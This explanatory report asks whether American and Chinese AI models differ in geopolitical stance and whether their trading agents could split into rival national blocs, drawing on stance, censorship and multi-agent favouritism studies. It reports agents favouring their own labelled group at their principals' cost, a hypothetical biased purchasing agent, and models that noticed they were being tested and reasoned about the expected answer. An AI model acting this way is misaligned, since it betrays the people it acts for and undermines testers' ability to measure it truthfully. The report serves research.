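# American and Chinese AI models: their geopolitical leanings and whether their agents would form rival blocs

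## What it would take for AI agents to form national blocs

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, and firms in both countries have started to let these models buy, sell and bargain for them. A lighting retailer in Ohio that wants 2,000 desk lamps might use a purchasing agent that runs on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. A factory in Zhejiang might answer through a selling agent that runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two agents would negotiate the price, minimum order, delivery date and who pays for shipping. Would agents from these rival countries deal with each other as readily as agents from the same country would, or would agents come, over time, to deal mainly with others built in their own country?

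The lamp deal is invented, but it is only slightly beyond what agents do now. In July 2026 Alibaba.com, Alibaba's business-to-business marketplace, released a tool whose agent contacts several suppliers at once, compares their offers and negotiates within limits the buyer sets, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. The agent can use one supplier's best terms as a reference point when negotiating with the others. The user must approve prices, terms and purchase orders and confirm each payment, so the agent cannot close a deal on its own. An earlier Alibaba sourcing agent ran on Qwen, according to SQ Magazine.

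Sellers also use agents. The Taiwanese reporter 楊 (2026), in *外貿邁向A2A時代！ Alibaba.com推出Smart Assistant Agent AI營運中心*, described an Alibaba.com product that handles buyers' inquiries around the clock. One Taiwanese firm said its AI assistant worked out what a German machine dealer wanted and changed the quote, which had included delivery and import duty, to cover costs only as far as the port of loading. The order came to $17,000. Alibaba.com says that trade between businesses is moving towards agents dealing with agents, and *AI agents give "world's supermarket" faster lanes to global markets* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists matching between buyers' and sellers' agents among the changes already under way. Alibaba.com and Xinhua are both interested parties, and the deals they describe in detail have a human on at least one side. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026),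 a research paper on procurement, says only that agents are "beginning to search, bargain, and transact on behalf of users".

Claude and Qwen are model families, which are sets of related models that one developer releases under one name. Two others are GPT, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. A model's developer origin is the home country of the company that built it. An agent is an AI model set up to take actions, such as sending messages, buying or negotiating, rather than only answer questions. Its principal is the person, company or state it acts for, here the retailer or the factory. The word "principal" comes from agency law, which covers relationships in which one party acts on another's behalf and under the other's control (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

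*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers make a model. They first train it on an enormous body of text and other material, which produces a base model that predicts text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. This shapes what the model says and what it refuses.

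An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. People often call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and pipeline, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. The framework also stresses that a company can open a closed model later but cannot take back an open one that others have already copied.

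### The developer and the principal can belong to different countries

Companies and their staff often use models from another country, unlike in the lamp deal, where an American model works for an American firm and a Chinese model for a Chinese one. For *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, an Associated Press report, Chan and O'Brien (2026) interviewed the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the American organisation behind the Firefox browser. He had moved much of his daily work to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, and had earlier used another Chinese model to manage his calendar, documents and email. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to save money. On OpenRouter, a platform that tracks data across AI models, the five most popular models over the month before the report were all Chinese.

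American business does not run on Chinese models, however. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that such models were "far from the norm" in large companies in August and that many executives were still experimenting. Still, the mixed case exists, and the price gap that produces it matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent processes far more text during a long task.

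Open weights also make it harder to assign a model's developer a single nationality. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes how the American legal software company built Tenet by post-training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for legal work. OpenAI is one of Harvey's backers, and The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* noted how odd it was for an American firm's privileged client work to rely on Chinese weights. Tenet is American by company, but much of what it learned came from Moonshot's training. K3 may in turn derive partly from an American model. The Trump administration has accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build it from an Anthropic model, though Beijing rejects the wider charge that Chinese startups illicitly copy American models. Any account of Tenet's developer origin has to name both Harvey and Moonshot,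 and which matters more depends on whether a model's leanings come mainly from its base or from its post-training.

Chinese military researchers have also trained their systems on the outputs of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents summarised in OODA Loop's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes one case in which researchers could not put classified material into a commercial model. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks.

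The developer's nationality matters even when the agent works for somebody else, because the developer's influence continues after the sale. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that the developer chose every feature of the system a user deals with, maintains it, and may revise it. With an open-weight model that a firm runs on its own machines, the power to revise passes to the firm. The legal consequence, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), is that values a developer builds in can conflict with the loyalty an agent owes its principal. The company that deploys the agent can also create a conflict. The paper's example is a shopping assistant whose hidden instructions favour certain sellers. The shopper gets an acceptable product but never learns that a cheaper one was available.

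A national leaning could work in the same way. If the Ohio retailer ran its purchasing agent on Qwen, and Qwen gave easier terms to other Chinese-built agents, the retailer would lose money because of its agent's bias. An American model that was hard on Chinese-built agents would also cost the retailer money, though the owner might mistake the bias for ordinary hard bargaining.

Mixed cases, such as an American firm using a Chinese-built agent, can also show what divides agents, if anything does. If every American firm used American models, every Chinese firm used Chinese ones, and the two sets of agents seldom dealt with each other, the cause could be the models, but it could equally be the instructions the firms gave their agents. When an American firm's Chinese-built agent sides with the firm, its behaviour follows the firm rather than the developer. The opposite is true if it sides with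 other Chinese-built agents.

A model also does not necessarily share the outlook of its developer's home government. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) warns governments that "sovereignty cannot be inferred from ownership alone" and advises them to test a model against their actual policies before giving it sensitive work.

### Five links from leanings to blocs

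A bloc, in the sense that matters here, is a set of agents from one developer origin that cooperate with each other and hold back from agents of the rival origin. For the models' own leanings to produce such blocs, five things would have to be true:

1. Models differ in geopolitical stance by developer origin. Geopolitical stance is a model's measured tendency to favour one country's position, narrative or interests over another's.
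2. The difference affects what agents do, and not only how they answer questions.
3. Agents can tell who built the agent they are dealing with.
4. Agents treat those of their own developer origin better.
5. The better treatment adds up to lasting separation.

Researchers have measured differences in stance between American and Chinese models, but these appear in answers about borders, wars and governments, and the lamp deal involves none of those. For the differences to affect actions, the purchasing agent would have to do something like rank a Vietnamese factory above the Zhejiang one when price, quality and delivery were equal, or warn of political risk only for the Chinese offer.

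Even that would fall short of a bloc. An agent that avoids Chinese factories is reacting to the party the other agent represents, and would avoid the Zhejiang factory just as much if the factory's selling agent ran on Claude. For a bloc to form, a leaning about countries would have to become a leaning about agents based on who built them, which isn't guaranteed.

An agent can also act on such a leaning only if it has some idea which model it is dealing with. A message that offers lamps at $9.80 each does not include the name of the model that wrote it, and the buyer normally has no reason to ask. The purchasing agent might find out from a label, meaning information shown to an agent about who or what another agent is, whether true or false. It might also guess from the way the message is written. Either source can mislead it, since the factory could declare a false origin or change models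 during the talks.

Even if an agent knows who developed the agent it is dealing with, treating its own side better is in-group favouritism only when nothing else differs. A purchasing agent that prefers a Michigan seller because its lamps will arrive three weeks sooner is doing its job. A clean test keeps the wording of the offer identical and changes only the stated developer of the agent making it.

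Favouritism would then have to last even though it costs the agents' owners money. A retailer who finds that its agent turned down the cheapest lamps can overrule the agent or replace the model, and approval steps like Alibaba.com's give the owner a chance to notice. But an owner who approves the final order sees only the offers the agent brought back, not the suppliers it never contacted or dropped after one message, so a small bias early in the search could persist for a long time without anyone objecting.

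National blocs would form only if all five links held, which is less likely than any one of them holding. As an illustration, if each link had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 17% of the time (0.7^5). A test that finds American and Chinese models giving different answers about Taiwan is evidence about only one link, stance. Concluding from it that their agents would form rival blocs takes four more inferences.

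### Splits that do not start with the models' leanings

The arithmetic covers only one route to separation. Agents could also divide because of how they are labelled. Suppose two copies of the same model are each told that the other comes from a rival country. Their stances cannot differ by developer origin, because they have the same developer. If they still bargain harder with each other than with copies labelled as friendly, the label caused the difference. Recognition, favouritism and lasting separation can therefore occur without any difference in stance or any effect of stance on action. Forecasts based only on stance could miss this kind of division, and training a model to be perfectly neutral on every territorial dispute might not prevent it.

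Governments could also separate agents by forbidding their agencies or firms to let their agents deal with agents built in the rival country. Agents could follow such a rule without having any preference of their own. Existing controls mostly restrict access to technology. American-led restrictions keep advanced chips from China, and in 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which kept them offline for more than two weeks. Chan and O'Brien reported in July that the US government was also considering restrictions on Chinese models.

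Controls on access to AI models can either reduce or increase firms' use of the other country's models. If American firms could use only American models and Chinese firms only Chinese ones, any dispute between the two countries' firms would also have American models on one side and Chinese models on the other. But the head of the model-testing company Arena told the Associated Press that restricting an American model can immediately open the market to a Chinese competitor. Some firms that lose one supplier will turn to the other country's.

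### Sorting, and how to recognise it

Separation is a matter of degree and can be measured by sorting, the extent to which agents deal more often, or on better terms, with their own group than chance would produce. If 50 American-built and 50 Chinese-built agents met at random, each would have 49 possible partners in its own group and 50 in the other, so roughly 500 of every 1,000 deals would be between agents of the same group. If 800 were, that would be strong sorting.

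The 80% is meaningful only when compared with the 50% expected by chance. If one group makes up a share *p* of a large population and the other group makes up the rest, random meeting puts a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of dealings inside the groups. With 90% of agents American-built and 10% Chinese-built, this comes to 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, so 80% would be slightly less than chance.

Even without favouritism, agents in real markets don't trade with each other at random. If most buyers are American and most sellers are Chinese, most deals will be between the two groups, whatever the agents prefer. Language, time zones and a shared trading platform can instead keep deals within a group. A fair baseline is therefore the same market, with the same agents in the same roles but the developers' names hidden. Sorting can also change the terms of deals without changing their number, as when a selling agent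 charges agents of its own origin $9.50 for the lamp and everyone else $10.

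## Four views on whether rival blocs of agents will form

Researchers and analysts have mostly argued about individual steps that could lead to rival blocs. Some think a model reflects its maker's politics. Others find that American and Chinese models largely agree. A third group finds that agents divide by labels and habits, whatever their politics. A fourth expects governments and firms to separate the agents. Not all of these views conflict, since a government could separate two agents that agree about everything.

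### Models carry their makers' politics

Tijl De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, is part of a team that had models from several countries describe political figures and then rate how favourable the descriptions were. He starts from the premise that no model can be neutral. A short account of a dissident has to open with some fact, such as her prize or her conviction, and either choice favours someone. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved" (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

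Companies make these choices differently, and the team found that the results mostly matched the outlook people associate with each company's country. Western models described figures linked to human rights more favourably, while Chinese models favoured figures linked to state stability. De Bie grants that the effects may be small in isolation but expects them to matter because so many people will use the models. He concludes that choosing a model also means choosing an "ideological lens".

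In an article on the Australian website The Strategist, Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih extend the argument to decision models, which give other software a quick verdict, such as whether to hire or reject a candidate. *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026), a summary of their article by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that decision models built on Chinese models tended to pass over candidates who backed independence for Xinjiang and to remove jokes about Xi Jinping. Western companies that choose Qwen because it is cheap and easy to get can build this bias into their own decision models. Readers can discount a slanted answer, but a firm may not notice slanted hiring decisions because it may never look at the applicants the model rejected.

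On this view, the bias spreads partly because Beijing wants Chinese models used abroad. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, describes official "information guidance", open-source releases and overseas expansion as parts of the same Chinese strategy.

The two groups want different remedies. De Bie compares AI to the press, which democracies keep free without requiring it to be neutral, and he would use regulation to prevent monopolies so that people can choose among many models. Balafoutis and his co-authors want companies to disclose which model they built on, and democratic governments to test for Chinese political bias and encourage companies to build on Western models. If many governments followed the second proposal, they would push the two countries' models apart.

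None of these papers predicts that agents will form blocs. Their evidence covers how models describe people and whom they screen out, so it is still an inference that a model's leaning about a country would extend to the agents built there.

The view is also hard to reconcile with the idea of two national camps. De Bie's team found clear differences within each country. Google's Gemini favoured progressive values and xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism, while Alibaba's Qwen looked more international than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. If an American company's product inherits the leanings of the Chinese model it is built on, the divide is among American companies rather than between the two countries.

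Some evidence that a model's origin matters has little to do with national loyalty. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Chinese models stood out in simulated nuclear crises for their readiness to threaten nuclear use. Such a model is dangerous to any government that asks it for advice, including China's.

### The models mostly agree

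Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich calls the danger of AI nationalism "overhyped" and says "there is no LLM war of ideologies" (*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the university's account of his study). He and Federico Germani had American, Chinese and French models judge statements on disputed topics, including geopolitics. When the researchers did not say who had written a statement, the models' judgements were very similar.

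He reasons that if DeepSeek had Beijing's point of view and OpenAI's models had Washington's, they should disagree about a paragraph on Taiwan no matter who wrote it. Since they mostly agreed, they probably do not hold opposed ideologies. One weakness is that the models wrote the statements themselves, and may have produced few of the blunt nationalist claims they would have disagreed about.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, give a reason why models from rival countries might resemble each other. They compared models' answers to surveys of moral values with the answers of Chinese and American people, and found that both countries' models answered more like Americans. Because companies keep so much about training secret, the researchers can only suggest causes:

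- About half the text on the internet is in English, so English speakers' values may be over-represented in what models learn.
- Developers commonly train models to be harmless, which is close to the moral concern with care that the American participants emphasised more than the Chinese ones did.
- Some Chinese developers may have trained on the outputs of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek, and absorbed American values along with the skills.

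If shared text and methods produce a shared outlook, American and Chinese models should stay alike for as long as they have both in common. Their agents would then have no political reason to avoid each other, though this is an inference, because neither team studied how agents deal with one another. Haslett and colleagues are more worried than Spitale. They see AI models as instruments in a contest for influence between states, and they suggest that China may struggle to project its own norms through AI.

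Shared values also leave plenty to disagree about. Two neighbours can both believe theft is wrong and still go to court over who owns the land between their houses. The surveys Haslett and colleagues used cover matters such as divorce and corporal punishment, not the South China Sea. Haslett and colleagues could therefore be right about morals while De Bie's team is right about political figures.

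Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, falls between the two camps. Working for Vals AI, a model-testing company, he asked models politically sensitive questions about China and summed up the results as "It's complicated." Chinese models often endorsed official positions, but some also criticised the Chinese government bluntly. Their pro-China lean typically shrank when he ran them inside software for coding agents. This gives some support to the view that agents will be less political than chatbots, although these agents were answering questions rather than buying or bargaining.

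Spitale and Germani also found that every model, including DeepSeek, agreed with a text less when it was attributed to a person from China. This bias counts against neutrality, but American and Chinese models shared it. If agents treated trading partners the same way, Chinese-built agents would be biased against Chinese partners, which is the opposite of what a national bloc requires.

### Agents divide by labels, or by what they have watched

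In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel published evidence that people favour members of their own group even when the group is arbitrary and they gain nothing by doing so. Two recent studies report similar behaviour in AI agents but differ on its cause.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attribute clustering among agents to the labels they see. The researchers put agents from several American and Chinese open-weight families into groups with a common goal. When agents could see one another's model family, they clustered by family, although nothing in the task rewarded this. They still clustered by label when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours, but stopped when the labels were hidden. Because the agents clustered even by false labels, differences between the underlying models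 cannot explain the clusters.

The researchers think this matters outside the laboratory because companies increasingly combine models from several developers, and a model's name can reach other agents by accident, for instance in a message header. Agents could therefore split in ordinary use without anyone intending it. The researchers propose showing each agent only what the others can do, and keeping the record of who built each one in the software that coordinates them.

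Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that a group label has little effect by itself. Chen had agents share points in groups with arbitrary names. The group name alone had a large effect when agents could be generous without giving up their own points, but most of that effect disappeared when they had to give some up. How they had seen their group behave then mattered most. Agents that had watched their group favour itself usually did the same, even towards strangers with the group's label. When the record showed a group treating everyone equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. The stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's own record than to its group.

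These accounts lead to different predictions about the Ohio lamp deal. If Del Giudice and colleagues are right, the retailer's Claude agent might favour a seller as soon as it learned that the seller also ran on Claude. Chen's results suggest that the shared model would matter little, because accepting a worse price costs the retailer money. The agent would be more likely to favour a Claude seller after seeing other Claude agents give each other discounts. Even then, a Qwen seller that had delivered on time for two years could win the order.

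Neither study tested countries, so applying the results to national blocs is again an inference. Del Giudice and colleagues used Qwen and GLM, both Chinese families, but measured division by family, not whether the Chinese families sided together against the American ones. If agents divide by family, a market with five families could have five factions, and Qwen agents would treat GLM agents no better than GPT agents. For two national blocs to form, the labels would have to name countries, or agents would have to group the families by country on their own.

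Chen tested only American models, and the groups had names such as Blue and Gold. In live play, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two recent Claude models showed almost no favouritism. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history of two polarised groups. If agents in a real market behave as Chen's did, early dealings would matter a great deal. A market whose first agents treated both countries' agents fairly might stay open, while one that began during a trade dispute might not.

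### Governments and firms will do the separating

Agents don't fully control whom they deal with. Companies choose which software their staff may use, governments choose what their offices may buy, and engineers decide which systems can connect. Writers who expect these decisions to separate American and Chinese agents don't need to claim anything about the models' preferences.

In *Beijing Published the Blueprint for a National AI Agent Operating System*, Russ Wilcox (russwilcoxdata) makes the forecast most directly about agents. It is based on protocols, the shared formats that let one company's agent exchange messages or requests with another company's systems. Developers outside China are settling on the Model Context Protocol, which came from Anthropic, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which came from Google. In June 2026 China's industry ministry published a three-year plan that calls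 for a Chinese protocol and mentions neither of the others. Wilcox expects China to build its protocol into its mobile networks. He predicts that by some point between 2028 and 2030, agents inside China and agents outside it will use different protocols and "won't interoperate."

China has already taken the first step toward separation. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that China's national standards body released guidance documents introducing a domestic agent protocol. But SESEC also gives more ordinary motives than separation. Officials wanted to connect agents that currently cannot work together and to deal with agent identity, on which there is no international consensus.

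A Chinese protocol would not necessarily cut China's agents off from others. Software can translate between formats, and a Zhejiang factory that exports lamps has good reason to support its customers' protocol as well as its own. The split that Wilcox describes would also depend on where agents run rather than who built them. A Qwen agent on a server in Ohio would use the protocols that other agents in Ohio use, so two Qwen agents running in different countries could be on opposite sides of the split.

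Other writers expect governments to split only some parts of AI. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that policy can separate the two countries' hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily to be fully separated, partly because nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

Dong Jielin reaches a similar conclusion in *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), an essay in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报). Dong expects a zone that American platforms dominate, an independent Chinese system and mixed areas between them. In this forecast, governments set the borders through security rules, market access and regulation. The two industries are still closely connected. Chinese open models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and Dong points out that Chinese developers rely on American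 infrastructure to reach users.

Washington and Beijing are also building rival alliances of countries. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The US State Department says a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while engaging substantively in initiatives with a competing vision. Kazakhstan joined both groups anyway, about three weeks apart. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. A country's membership in either group does not by itself stop its companies' agents from dealing with anyone.

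Governments and businesses do not always have the same aims either. Tao (2026) reported in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, published in China's state-run Global Times, that the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, although Microsoft had already made a DeepSeek model available to its cloud customers. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an International Telecommunication Union initiative on identity for people and agents, came to the summit wanting to know how Chinese agents could work with systems from elsewhere.

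Even a strict ban on buying a model doesn't stop a government's agents from dealing with outside agents that run on it. An agency that has removed DeepSeek could still use a GPT agent to order equipment from a supplier whose sales agent runs on DeepSeek. To prevent this, the government would also need a rule about which agents its own may deal with.

### The questions that divide the views

The views give different answers to five questions. Many of the predictions in the table are inferences from arguments about something narrower.

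| Question | Makers' politics | Models mostly agree | Labels or observed behaviour | Rules and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do stances differ by developer origin? | Yes, though companies in one country also differ | Only a little | They may, but division does not depend on it | They may, but separation does not depend on it |
| Do stances affect actions? | Yes, especially where nobody reviews the model's decisions | Too little to divide agents | Agents can divide without this | Agents can separate without this |
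| Do labels divide agents? | Mainly when they reveal something true about a model's politics | They can change judgements, but in the same direction for both countries' models | Del Giudice and colleagues: yes, even false ones. Chen: only weakly when favouritism is costly, unless agents have seen their group favour itself | They matter mostly because rules need a way to identify agents |
| Do agents favour their own country's agents? | Yes, if leanings about countries carry over to agents | No | Only if labels or past dealings make nationality the dividing line | Not by preference |
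| Can rules alone make blocs? | Yes, but some division would remain if the rules went | Yes, and the division would end with the rules | Yes, and habits formed under the rules might outlast them | Yes, though open weights, translation software and trade would leave gaps |

Small changes to the lamp deal could show which explanation is right. Suppose the Ohio retailer's agent keeps rejecting good offers from Chinese factories whose agents run on Qwen. If it accepts the same offers once the retailer hides the name Qwen, it was reacting to the name. If it still rejects them, and also rejects Chinese factories whose agents run on Claude, it is probably reacting to China rather than to Chinese-built agents. If the rejections stop only when the retailer drops a company rule against dealing with Chinese software, the agent may never have had a preference. Someone who thinks the models mostly agree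 would expect few such rejections without a rule.

These causes could act together. A few models with a slight national lean might favour their own side in early deals, and other agents might copy them. Officials who noticed two camps forming might then write rules that kept the camps apart. This sequence is conjecture, but each step needs only a weak version of one of the views. A lean too small to matter in any single deal could therefore still help start a bloc.

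## How much American and Chinese models differ on geopolitical questions

American and Chinese models differ most on a few subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. They differ much less on trade, and hardly at all on general moral values. The size of any gap depends partly on how researchers measure it.

### How researchers measure stance

Many researchers let a model write freely and have a judge, usually another AI model, label the text as favourable, neutral or critical. Free writing is close to how people use chatbots, but the judge can miss what a text leaves out. For example, it could label an essay on Tibet neutral even if the essay never mentions the Dalai Lama's exile.

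Other researchers make the model choose from fixed answers. These are easy to count, but some models agree with almost any statement. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, therefore ask every question in two opposite forms. In one pair, the first form states that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it. A model that agrees scores +1 on a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). The second form swaps "preserve" and "undermine", so agreeing with it scores −1.

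A model that agrees with both forms therefore looks pro-American if the researcher asks only the first, and neutral if the researcher averages the two. This happened with Mistral Small, a French model, which agreed with statements more readily than any other model in the test but averaged +0.05 across both forms. Qwen3.6 Plus changed its answers with the wording just as much as Mistral did, but it averaged −0.73, so a habit of agreeing does not fully explain its lean towards China.

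Fixed answers can also show whether naming a country changes a model's judgement. *Geopolitical alignment*, published in 2026, had models rate the same policy with different states named as its backers.

A third method counts refusals. It catches censorship that the other methods can miss, but a refusal doesn't clearly favour either side, so the way researchers score refusals can change which way a model appears to lean. Suppose researchers ask a model a question about the Chinese government ten times. It criticises the government in four answers (−1 each), defends it in two (+1 each) and refuses four times. Its average score is −0.2 if refusals count as 0, +0.2 if they count as pro-China, and −0.33 if the researchers leave them out. Readers can switch between these three rules in the charts Ozerov published for Vals AI.

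Finally, some researchers give models questionnaires written for people. No other method lets them compare a model's answers with those of thousands of Americans and Chinese people. But most of these questionnaires cover general values rather than geopolitics.

### Where American and Chinese models differ

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested four models on ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. It drew 60 political issues from about 13,400 news articles, with 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. It put each issue into 100 requests, using three framings and two languages, which made 36,000 prompts for each model.

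Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical, with a separate label for refusals. The researchers chose it because its labels came closest to those people had given 500 of the responses, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

The table adds together the two favourable labels and the two critical ones, for prompts in English. Most of the remaining responses were neutral.

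| Model | China issues: favourable | China issues: critical | US issues: favourable | US issues: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 11.9% | 39.7% | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1% | 34.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 12.8% | 27.1% | 13.2% | 19.0% |

All four models, including the Chinese ones, were critical of China at least twice as often as they were favourable. DeepSeek was about as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini. The national difference is clearer on American issues, where the American models were more often favourable than critical and the Chinese models were more often critical.

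The choice of issues probably made all the models look harsher than they would on an average subject, because the China list includes cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, and the American list includes gun violence. But every model got the same lists, so the choice affects the comparison between models less than it affects the percentages.

American and Chinese models differed most on subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet, censorship and Chinese cyber-espionage. Averaged over all 60 issues, the difference was modest. Lim and Röttger used a measure that is 0 when two sets of answers are distributed identically over the labels. It was 0.056 between American and Chinese models, slightly less than the 0.066 between English and Chinese prompts.

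Guey and colleagues found the same concentration with their reversed questions. They tested five Chinese models, five American models and Mistral in English and Mandarin, and collected 19,712 answers. The averages below cover both languages, and negative numbers indicate a pro-China lean.

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
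| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| The dollar and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

Over all seven topics, the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12. The gap of 0.87 is a little less than the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". Most of it comes from the Chinese models, all five of which leaned towards China, while the American models fell on both sides of zero. On trade and the dollar, both groups leaned towards China.

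These results are less firm than the number of answers makes them look. The researchers asked only one question on each topic, repeated with different presentations, so the Taiwan figure shows how models respond to one claim about an American defence commitment. A question about Taiwan's seat in international bodies might produce a different gap.

Models' descriptions of people show a similar pattern. Tijl De Bie's argument that models carry their makers' outlook is based on *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), since published in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence. In the study, 19 models described 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, from prompts that did not mention opinions. Each model then judged its own description in a new conversation, where it was told only that "someone" had written it.

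This method avoids asking models for their opinions outright, which often produces unstable answers. But each model graded its own writing, so a model that mistook a slanted portrait for a neutral one would have appeared neutral.

Buyl and colleagues compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians, for example, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison shows a larger difference than origin alone would produce, because the language changes along with the developer's country. When they compared regions across all the languages, models from Arab countries stood out most, not Chinese models.

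### What refusals add

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 paper by Pan and Xu in PNAS Nexus, found a much larger gap. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

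Some of the answers the Chinese models did give were badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models.

These percentages describe the subjects on which a gap was most likely. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. On 30 less sensitive questions, the two groups differed much less. The study is also a poor guide to current models, because Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models date from that year.

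Newer studies disagree about how often Chinese models still refuse. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The rates differed mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to respond, so the 53% is not the rate at which they repeated propaganda.

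Ozerov, by contrast, found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but that other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) had already described two reports of Beijing-friendly answers from Chinese models, after a year in which most reports had been about refusals. Ozerov's results may differ from NewsGuard's partly because NewsGuard tested finished chatbots. A company can add filters to its chatbot that are absent when a researcher or an agent connects to the model directly.

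American models refuse political questions too. *Model Audit*, a web page that applies a published study's method to newer models, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language, compared with 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Fortune (2026), a report by the Oversight Board found that American models sometimes behaved as if authoritarian countries' limits on political speech applied to users elsewhere. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of loyalty to Beijing unless the refusals are mostly about subjects that Beijing censors.

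### Current models

Ozerov's study from October 2026 covers the newest models. He asked hundreds of open questions and scored the answers from −1 to +1 for what he calls "pro-China lean". An answer counts as pro-China if it does any of the following:

- agrees with official Chinese positions and narratives;
- describes the Chinese government in a way that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive;
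- favours government authority when the question is about how things ought to be.

A model could meet this broad definition by agreeing with an official position because it is true, for instance that extreme poverty in China has fallen sharply. It could also meet it by favouring strong government everywhere, with no particular view of China. Because the scale measures only views of China, a low score can't show whether a model is accurate, hostile to Beijing or loyal to Washington.

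DeepSeek R1 is at the pro-China end of the results chart and the American model Grok 4.7 is at the other end, but American and Chinese models overlap in between. The American model Laguna S 2.1 ranks as more pro-China than the Chinese models Ling 3.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Two other American models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Gemini 4 Argon, also rank as more pro-China than MiMo. Solar Pro 4, from South Korea, ranks above four Chinese models.

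Still, the overlap is small. The chart has ten Chinese and eleven American models, and in 106 of the 110 pairs of one Chinese and one American model (96%), the Chinese model ranks as more pro-China. These rankings don't measure how far apart the models are.

The results changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, so a model's lean may be larger or smaller in a different format. With yes-or-no questions, the models also showed more signs of detecting that they were being tested, and reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Answers also varied with the language of the question and the country in which a model was told it was working.
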